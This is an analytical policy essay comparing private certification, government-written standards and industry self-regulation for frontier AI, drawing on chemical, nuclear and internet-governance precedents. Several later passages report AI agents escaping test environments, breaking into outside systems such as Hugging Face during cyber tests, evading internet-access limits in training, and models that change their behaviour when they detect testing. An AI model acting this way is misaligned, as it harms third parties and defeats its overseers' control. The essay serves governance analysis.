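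The theory's proponents have become more cautious about some of these substitutes. Börzel and Risse concede that outside powers and markets depend on functioning states elsewhere, and call the record of such help "selective at best". Börzel (2012), in *How Much Statehood Does It Take*, suggests that effective and legitimate governance may need at least some established state, even a foreign one. Börzel and Risse (2021), in *Governance Under Anarchy*, are more hopeful about places with weak states, and attribute success there to fair, transparent institutions that suit their purpose, leaders whom people accept, and social trust. Developers could build suitable institutions, but they would find it harder to gain acceptance from people who never chose them and may bear the risks.

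### Ball's case for private governance

In *On Private Governance*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the American policy researcher Dean Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to evaluate AI systems properly for safety or reliability, and that governments should generally avoid pursuing objectives they cannot define. Because governments can imprison people, constitutions are designed to make them slow and predictable. Private bodies lack that power, so society can let them experiment and change their rules quickly.

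He does not want the AI companies to govern alone. Private bodies could include academics and nonprofits, and several could compete. He admits that trusting the field with this much power is a risk, and asks for transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies.

Ball compares much of today's AI policy to debating environmental permits aboard a spacecraft heading for Mars, when the crew still has to work out how to produce food and water. One reader replied on Hyperdimensional that environmental rules would become urgent if somebody planned to pour toxic chemicals into the colony's water. That objection identifies the main weakness in the case for experimenting first, which, like the enforcement pyramid, depends on having a second chance.

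Ball also objects to a single public regulator on political grounds. AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and many others, and a central agency would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. He is equally wary of relying on tort law, under which people sue for injury or damage. If victims can sue a developer when somebody else misuses its model, judges and juries without technical expertise will write the first safety standards, one case at a time. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company.

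His alternative is a voluntary system:

1. A legislature creates a commission, on which heads of government agencies sit alongside members appointed by politicians.
2. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
3. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers can choose to apply for certification, and the body audits them once a year.
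4. A certified developer gains a safe harbour, which protects it from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws its certification.
6. The commission audits the bodies and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer under that body then loses its protection.

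The collective penalty in the last step is supposed to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If two developers choose the same lax body and the first causes a disaster, the second can then be sued too. A careful developer therefore has a reason to choose a strict body, though it could still suffer for a competitor's mistake.

The protection would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own test environment and began defrauding people, nor would it affect civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as ending the protection above some level of damage, perhaps $500 million. Alternatively, it could become a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

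### How much of the state remains

Under Ball's scheme, the state decides who may certify developers, how much certification protects them in court and when that protection lapses, but it sets no minimum standard that every developer must meet. Developers can opt out, unlike those in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. Lawmakers would set targets for the private certifying bodies only later, once they had better data on harms.

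The main incentive to join also comes from public law. Leaving other benefits aside, a developer gains by joining when certification costs less each year than the misuse lawsuits it can expect without it. Suppose that certification costs $20 million a year, and that an uncertified developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $5 billion judgment. The expected cost of lawsuits is then $100 million a year, far more than the cost of certification. If courts began to treat developers like phone companies, that expected cost would fall to zero and the safe harbour would be worth nothing. Ball thinks the phone company is the right comparison, so courts that agreed with him would remove the main incentive to join his scheme. Certification might still help developers win corporate customers, as he expects, but that is a much weaker reason to accept a demanding standard.

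The safe harbour would also prevent anyone injured through the misuse of a certified model from recovering damages from its developer. The developer would then have one less reason to be careful, so audits and the fear of losing certification would have to motivate it instead.

Ball's weaker version has since reached the Ohio legislature. A bill there would give developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if they submit to checks by a licensed private verifier, according to Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. But Hadfield and Freedman want government to set the outcomes, as in Hadfield's other proposals, so their version is a form of baseline regulation.

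### The internet's naming system as a test

The strongest example of governance without government is probably the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, which coordinates domain names and machines' numerical addresses. According to Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), the people building the internet decided in 1997 that a "global Internet community", rather than governments, should make policy for these names and addresses. ICANN followed in 1998. It is a California nonprofit that exercises its authority through private contracts.

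The US government supervised ICANN and controlled the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, for much longer than planned. A 1998 US policy paper called for this control to end by 30 September 2000. It ended in October 2016, as the political scientist Milton Mueller recounts in a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). The delay was partly due to ICANN's early instability. In 2002, its president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it.

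American control also provoked other countries. Mueller's *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* describes years of conflict over sovereignty and US power. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, which made it harder for Washington to oppose government control of the internet at the United Nations while exercising it at home. The Commerce Department announced in 2014 that it would give up its control of ICANN.

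ICANN worked under delegation from the US government until 2016 and has run without its supervision for the decade since. Hadfield and Freedman describe the delegation as current and treat ICANN as evidence that private governance needs public authority. Its decade of independence is better evidence for self-governance than they allow. But ICANN became independent only after 18 years of government backing, so it does not show that a new body could manage without that backing from the start.

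Internet names are also easier to govern than AI safety. If a company set up a rival list of domains, most internet users could not reach those domains, so leaving the common system mainly hurts whoever leaves. A developer that abandons a safety agreement may save money and release its model sooner, while other people bear much of the risk. ICANN also has a narrow task, and its bylaws forbid it from regulating content.

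Mueller strongly favours self-governance on the internet, but in a speech on the Internet Governance Project's site he dismisses calls for global governance of AI. He argues that AI has no equivalent of the internet's root zone and that the interests of those involved differ too much, especially on national security. A pact among a handful of American developers would be easier than a global one, but its members would still need some leverage over a company that left.

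Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to the root zone, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. Governments already restrict their export. Ball opposes using chips to police AI at home, partly because monitoring built into the hardware could let the state spy on all AI computing. Developers do not control the chip supply, so they would need chipmakers or the state to cut off a company that broke the pact.

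## The case that government should write the safety standards itself

Some critics of the industry want public officials to decide how safe a frontier model must be, check whether it is that safe, and stop it if it is not. They do not want developers to write the safety standards, either alone or together. Twenty organisations and five individuals made this case in a letter to the US Senate on 16 September 2026, after several AI agents had escaped their developers' control. One signatory, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), published the letter.

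The signatories want Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They write that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They also ask for compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed.

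Three weeks later, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that would give much of this work to federal agencies. NIST would write standards for catastrophic risks, including agents that escape from test environments. Government and outside experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before releasing a model (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The principles are not yet a bill and leave the penalties undecided. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill that called only for voluntary testing standards (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

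Even these proposals leave developers something to write. ARI's more detailed blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would still have each developer publish its own framework, but a regulator would set the minimum that every framework has to meet and could order a halt in an emergency. This puts the proposal between baseline rules and direct commands. It differs from lighter proposals mainly in who decides whether a framework is good enough.

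### Four premises

The argument for government standards has four premises:

1. Developers gain from releasing models early, while other people bear most of the harm if a model is dangerous.
2. How much risk people should bear is a choice for the public.
3. Some harms cannot be undone, so somebody has to check for them in advance.
4. If the law judges a company by the company's own document, the company can weaken the document.

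If all four hold, a public body should set the standard before release, and developers should not be able to lower it.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause may not be enough to prevent early release, because a court cannot take more than a company has. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion, a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a $5 billion safeguard would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard would save the public $10 billion on average but the developer at most $2 billion, so liability alone would not persuade the developer to buy it.

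A stronger objection is that governments also gain from rapid AI development. The White House supports it because it believes that the United States must outpace China, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials who think this way may write weak standards. ARI proposes to bind them by statute. The regulator could add new areas of risk but not remove the original ones, and could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. This would stop officials from weakening a good standard later, but not from setting a low one at the start.

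ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should contribute to the standards, but adds that "input is different from authorship". Hadfield and Clark would object that officials can choose the acceptable risk without also writing the technical requirements. ARI argues that outside examiners could eventually judge whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is adequate. The proposed FRONTIER Act would instead have licensed private verifiers assess whether a developer's mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

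The public also has little say in a standard that officials write in secret. The White House finished a framework for voluntary testing by early August 2026 and kept it confidential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive", but CBS News could not establish what standard the reviewers had applied. In its letter, the coalition asks for transparent evaluations, and ARI proposes that the regulator publish every framework in a catalogue.

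The premise about irreversible harm is the hardest to dispute, though delay also does harm. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and a model that speeds up medical research may save lives. Suppose that a month's review costs society $2 billion in lost benefits, and that the disaster it might prevent would cost $500 billion. The review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. Reviewers who cannot recognise a dangerous model would not achieve even that small reduction.

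ARI proposes emergency orders for dangers that the standards miss. Named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it from service. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Gathering such evidence in three days would be difficult unless examiners already knew the model well. This is one reason ARI wants them to supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

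Finally, a company can weaken its own document, even under California's statute. ARI's rising minimum would prevent this, but it could also discourage developers from revealing stronger safeguards. If one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next cycle. Economists found that Soviet factory managers held back output for a similar reason, because planners responded to a good year by raising the next year's target. But a developer that already has the safeguard may be glad to see its rivals pay for it, so the effect could go either way.

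### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to give the government early access to their models, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. In the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), the congressman complained that "its purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". His bill would make the review compulsory. As MeriTalk describes it, the procedure has five steps:

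1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for the models that the law covers, in coordination with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys one that it has substantially modified, it gives the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if it needs them, but New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it can do so only once.
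4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it deploys the model.
5. If the government does not finish the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

A developer that submitted a model on 1 March would therefore have an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April at the latest. If it had heard nothing by then, it could go ahead.

This is much closer to a direct command than California's law, because an agency can make release depend on changes the developer did not choose. But the coalition's signatories want general standards that apply to every developer, whereas the NSA would make recommendations about one model at a time. The review also comes before release, so it would do little about agents that cause damage during training or testing. ARI covers this gap by counting a developer's internal use of a model as deployment.

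The provision for a missed deadline matters most. It protects developers from an agency that delays a release indefinitely without giving a reason, but it also lets Congress disable the law by underfunding the reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal, which combines compulsory testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with a deadline. It warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

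The workload depends heavily on what counts as a substantial modification. If ten developers each submitted six new or modified models a year, the NSA would receive 60. At 30 days each, it would have about five reviews under way at any time, and about ten if it always used the extension. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total. The NSA is far larger than CAISI and knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but it would probably have to borrow expertise in biology.

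### What drug and nuclear regulators know

American drug law once treated silence in much the same way. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period to up to 180 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's examiner, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress reversed the default, and companies now cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. Commercial nuclear reactors also need a licence before they can operate.

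Refusing permission until the evidence is good enough makes sense when people broadly agree on what counts as good evidence. The FDA can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not, and the pill sold later has the same chemistry as the one in the trial. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows the physics of a reactor and has decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Engineers use both to estimate the chance of a serious accident, which the commission can compare with a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

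AI regulators have no equivalent of these measurements. They can count how often a model refuses a set of dangerous requests, but they cannot use the result to calculate the chance of an epidemic. A model may also behave differently after a customer connects it to new tools, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Basic terms are unsettled too. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not agreed on what counts as a reportable critical incident.

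Supporters of licensing can answer that drug and nuclear regulators did not start with this knowledge either. Controlled trials became routine partly because the 1962 law demanded them. The government licensed commercial reactors for years before the first full estimate of accident risk appeared in 1975. Until then, it relied on wide safety margins, such as containment buildings and distance from cities. An AI regulator could likewise start by limiting who may use a model's most dangerous functions, and require better evidence before widening access.

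Governments also know some things that developers do not, particularly about weapons and foreign attackers. Cantwell wants the national laboratories and federal experts in biodefence and nuclear security to lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Officials have also begun to write fairly specific guidance. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices include strict lists of the network addresses an agent may reach and ways to shut it down quickly. Congress could make such practices compulsory without waiting for a precise measure of risk.

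### Money, staff and independence

Somebody still has to check that developers comply, and CAISI, the American body best placed to do it, is small. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for the year by including half of a two-year loan. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares only the $10 million with the British budget, for a ratio of about one to eight. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

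| Body or proposal | Annual funding |
|---|---|
| CAISI, regular appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI, including its share of the loan | About $15 million |
| CAISI under a House bill that would write it into law | $20 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, calculated from the two ratios | $80–90 million |
| CAISI under the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |

Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI discovered.

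Opponents of government-written standards conclude that the state should delegate the work. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire licensed private verifiers, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. But delegation still requires competent officials, as Hadfield and Clark accept. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, which signed the coalition's letter, as saying the draft Act is "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

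ARI expects the government to run short of time before it runs short of competence. Officials would examine every developer at first, and private verifiers would take over some of the routine work if enough good ones emerged. Funding looks like an easier problem. American drug companies and reactor operators already pay fees that cover much of their regulators' costs. If ten frontier developers split an annual budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $10 million, at most a tenth of what a developer must spend on training before ARI's proposal covers it.

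A larger budget would not protect CAISI's examiners from a president who disliked their findings. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November, the centre had a new name and no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish might protect the examiners, but the letter asks for neither.

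The United States has also issued orders without much technical advice. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Fable shortly before the Commerce Department suspended it, but Transformer reports that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision, which followed a struggle among the president's advisers. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. This record is a reason to distrust official orders, but it also strengthens the case for governing them by statute. Developers already face government orders, and a law could at least require officials to publish their criteria and defend their evidence in court.

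## Does self-regulation hold up without a state behind it?

The American chemical and nuclear industries each began to regulate themselves after a disaster. Chemical companies adopted a detailed programme with almost no penalties. Nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants, while a federal agency kept the power to shut them down. Studies of both allow a comparison of self-regulation with and without a state behind it, although the two industries also differ in other ways.

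### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

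Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company decided by how much. Every year, a company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

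King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. The comparison had four steps:

1. Weight 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of an accidental spill that requires emergency action. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
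2. Predict how much a plant of a given size in a given sector would emit that year, with the formula E* = α + β₁s + β₂s², where s is the plant's size.
3. Subtract the prediction from the plant's actual emissions. A positive result means that the plant is dirtier than similar plants.
4. Average the results for all of a company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and see how the company's score changes from year to year.

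The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sectors. Once in the programme, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, to remove lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore hesitate to say that the programme made its members worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

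Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the decline sped up after 1990. The acceleration came from companies outside the programme, while members improved no faster than before, so the total alone could have made the programme look more effective than it was. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to non-members.

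The study's models explain little of the variation in emissions, partly because a plant's pollution can drop suddenly when it installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The data do not cover worker safety or readiness for accidents, where the programme might have done more good. But Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified weaknesses in the programme's incentives without using these data.

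The programme did help its members financially. Before it began, an accident at one company tended to lower the share prices of others in the industry. According to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, these losses became much smaller once it was in place. Responsible Care therefore protected the industry's reputation without measurably improving its members' conduct, and King worries that regulators may give such programmes too much credit.

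Safety frameworks could have the same effect, because they are also largely procedures that companies set for themselves. A careless developer with a framework looks more like a careful one than it would without a framework. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the toxic release data. The state required every plant to report the same information, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, and researchers could not have discovered that the program had failed without it.

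### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended such a body. INPO evaluates its members' plants and presents the results to their chief executives. The executives see a ranking of plants from best to worst at a closed annual meeting, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

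In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, Rees concluded that the industry had regulated itself surprisingly well. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would threaten them all. They also had money at stake, because every operator had to contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant, as Reddy explains in a blog post on liability and insurance for AI.

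Rees studied one industry in depth, so there was no comparison group of similar operators without an institute. The absence of another major accident is also weaker evidence of improved safety than it looks. If 100 reactors ran for 45 years at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 64% chance of no core damage. If the reactors were three times as dangerous, the chance would still be 26%. Safety at the plants probably did improve, but showing that would require evidence about their daily operation.

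King and Lenox point out that INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had fewer members, and government regulation reduced competition between them. INPO also had the commission behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice, INPO showed the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then inspected the plant, and in one case ordered it shut down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates how the two bodies depended on each other. In June 1984, the commission proposed a $30,000 fine for safety violations there. That December, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance", according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A year later, INPO concluded that the plant was still getting worse. In March 1987, the commission confirmed that operators had been seen sleeping in the control room, its reactor safety chief told members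 of Congress (Murley, 1988, *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*). On 31 March, the commission ordered the plant to shut down.

INPO had found serious problems 27 months before the shutdown, but peer pressure did not fix them. The commission had the power to close the plant but was also slow to use it. It had at least one inspector at each operating plant but no clear guidelines on when to shut a plant down. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the commission was also leaving much of the oversight of plant management to INPO in the mid-1980s, after attempts to turn good management into a measurable standard had failed.

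A regulator that can still intervene can therefore delegate a lot to an industry body. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill took the same view when it considered a body like INPO for oil drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body should supplement strong federal regulation.

Ellis, INPO's former head, explained in a presentation at Stanford why other industries have struggled to copy it. He noted that utilities mostly operate in separate regions, use nearly identical technology and have few secrets to protect. Frontier developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and closely guard their training methods. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, includes every major developer except xAI, but Lawfare points out that it has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

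*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* is more optimistic. It draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that groups such as the Forum can use developers' expertise to deal with new risks. Such groups can certainly share information about attacks and tests, but stopping a member from releasing a profitable model would be much harder. Even INPO may now have trouble with newcomers. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged to it in April 2026, but Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups were reluctant to join.

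### When the threat of a law fades

INPO worked alongside an existing regulator. In Europe, industries have also regulated themselves to avoid new laws, which is closer to the position of AI developers in Washington. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied environmental agreements in the plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation had persuaded companies to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had prevented that legislation, officials exerted only weak control over how companies carried them out.

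The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to the market. A company that profits from doing what it promised has a reason to continue when officials lose interest. AI developers would probably keep protecting their model weights, but might cut back on tests for biological risks.

Two case studies cannot show how often this happens, and a credible threat does not always work even at the start. Meyer examined the European freight industry's attempt to agree on standards for intermodal transport, in which containers move between ships, trains and lorries. The European Commission's threat to legislate was credible, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the process, but the threat backfired. A threat can backfire when companies stop negotiating because they expect to do better under the law than under a private agreement. A large AI developer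 might likewise prefer a federal law to a strict industry standard if it expected the law to be weak or to burden its smaller rivals.

### Scores for AI promises

Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including on security testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, companies earned just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest. Most companies scored zero on the security of their model weights.

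A zero could mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security and did not disclose it. Outsiders could not tell which, and that is a problem with the commitments themselves. The study also covers earlier promises, made before most companies had published a safety framework.

METR later reviewed what companies had written in their frameworks and found that only eight of twelve contained conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute also considers what companies do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares voluntary commitments by frontier developers with five other arrangements, including the FDA's regulation of medical devices, and considers the commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. But he cannot tell whether governance is weak there because the models are hard to oversee or because the companies chose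 a weak design.

By his test, a company is accountable only if someone outside it can see what it did, require it to explain itself and impose consequences. The FDA can do all three with a medical device. A published framework helps outsiders see what the company did, but someone else has to require explanations and impose consequences. The framework may not even help outsiders see what happened if a model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, as Rost says recent models do.

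### The promises and pauses of 2026

Anthropic previously pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

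A developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so the change is understandable. But if every developer applied this condition, none would have to stop in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Incidents made public that summer tested what companies would do without such a pledge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Those incidents dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

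Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused some work for two weeks in August, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent evaded limits on its internet access during training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

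Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though no court or agency had ordered them to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the promise in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI, and its four embedded assessors followed in November.

These events can be read as a failure of self-regulation. The companies' safeguards did not keep their agents out of other people's computers, and the victims had never agreed to the risk. OpenAI learned it was responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public, so its monitoring was too slow for the company to stop the attack itself. Anthropic's incidents became public about three months after the first one. Each company also decided how long its pauses lasted and what counted as safe enough to resume.

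These events can also be read as evidence that self-regulation works. Developers disclosed embarrassing failures and accepted delays despite fierce competition. The strongest evidence for this reading is that OpenAI cancelled a valuable release after its own tests, before any customer could misuse the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed their work within weeks of discovering what their agents had done, whereas at Peach Bottom more than two years passed between INPO's first warning and the shutdown.

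The events show that developers sometimes restrain themselves when they recognise a serious problem, but not that they will recognise it in time or that the least careful company would do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the most closely watched developers. The pauses cannot settle whether the state matters, because both companies already knew from the Commerce Department's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June that Washington could stop a model.

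A written pledge turned out to be a poor guide to what a company would do. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it paused some work that summer. This is a mildly encouraging sign about the people in charge, but it makes their frameworks less useful to outsiders, who need to know in advance when a company will pause.

### An executive order and an accord

The Trump administration set up two voluntary arrangements in 2026, one shortly before these incidents became public and one after. Under the executive order of 2 June, a small group of national security officials develops a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities, and models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

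The order gives instructions to federal agencies, so it does not bind developers. A president generally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies. A developer can decline to take part, although one that wants government contracts or fears another suspension might hesitate.

Some work has followed, including the confidential testing framework and the review of Astra. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objected that there were still no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The federation recommends using government-funded research centres as independent assessors because they do not depend on developers for money.

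On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that lied about an audit might face a consumer protection claim for the lie, but not for failing to have the audit done.

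Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Without a penalty for breaking the accord, its overseer would have to rely on persuasion, publicity and whatever other powers the government has over the companies.

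The accord improves on the original Responsible Care because it requires an outside auditor, though Responsible Care itself later moved towards outside verification. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can also impose sanctions. The accord's auditor is at most informed and has no power to impose sanctions. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes often combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

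Héritier and Eckert's findings also suggest that if the accord persuades Congress that legislation is unnecessary, it will remove one of the companies' reasons for keeping to it. Companies would be most likely to break promises that bring them no commercial benefit, such as paying an auditor who might delay a release.

### Separating restraint from fear of a law

It is difficult to tell whether developers paused because they were worried about their models or about Congress, because a serious incident increases both worries. The most useful evidence would come from cases in which only one changes.

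An election or a failed bill could make legislation much less likely without changing how dangerous the models are. If developers then kept their evaluators and continued to delay models that failed internal tests, that would be good evidence of voluntary restraint. If they quietly reduced testing for biological risks while maintaining protections against theft, they would fit the pattern that Héritier and Eckert found. A federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would be an even better test, since developers would know that no new state law could bind them.

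By contrast, incidents that stay inside a company change what its managers know without changing the chances of a law. Embedded assessors could record when managers first saw a dangerous test result, when they stopped work, and whether they expected anyone outside to find out. A company that paused over problems nobody else knew about would show stronger evidence of self-restraint than one that paused only after a victim went public. The assessors would have to be free to publish these records, perhaps after a delay to protect security.

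Comparing developers would also help, because some release models in places where new legislation is unlikely and some are less visible to American politicians. If these developers showed similar restraint at a similar commercial cost, the threat of a law would explain less of that restraint. The cost matters because a company can easily delay a model that isn't ready to sell. It would be more revealing if a developer held back a finished model while a rival released a comparable one and took its customers.

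## Do baseline rules work better than direct commands?

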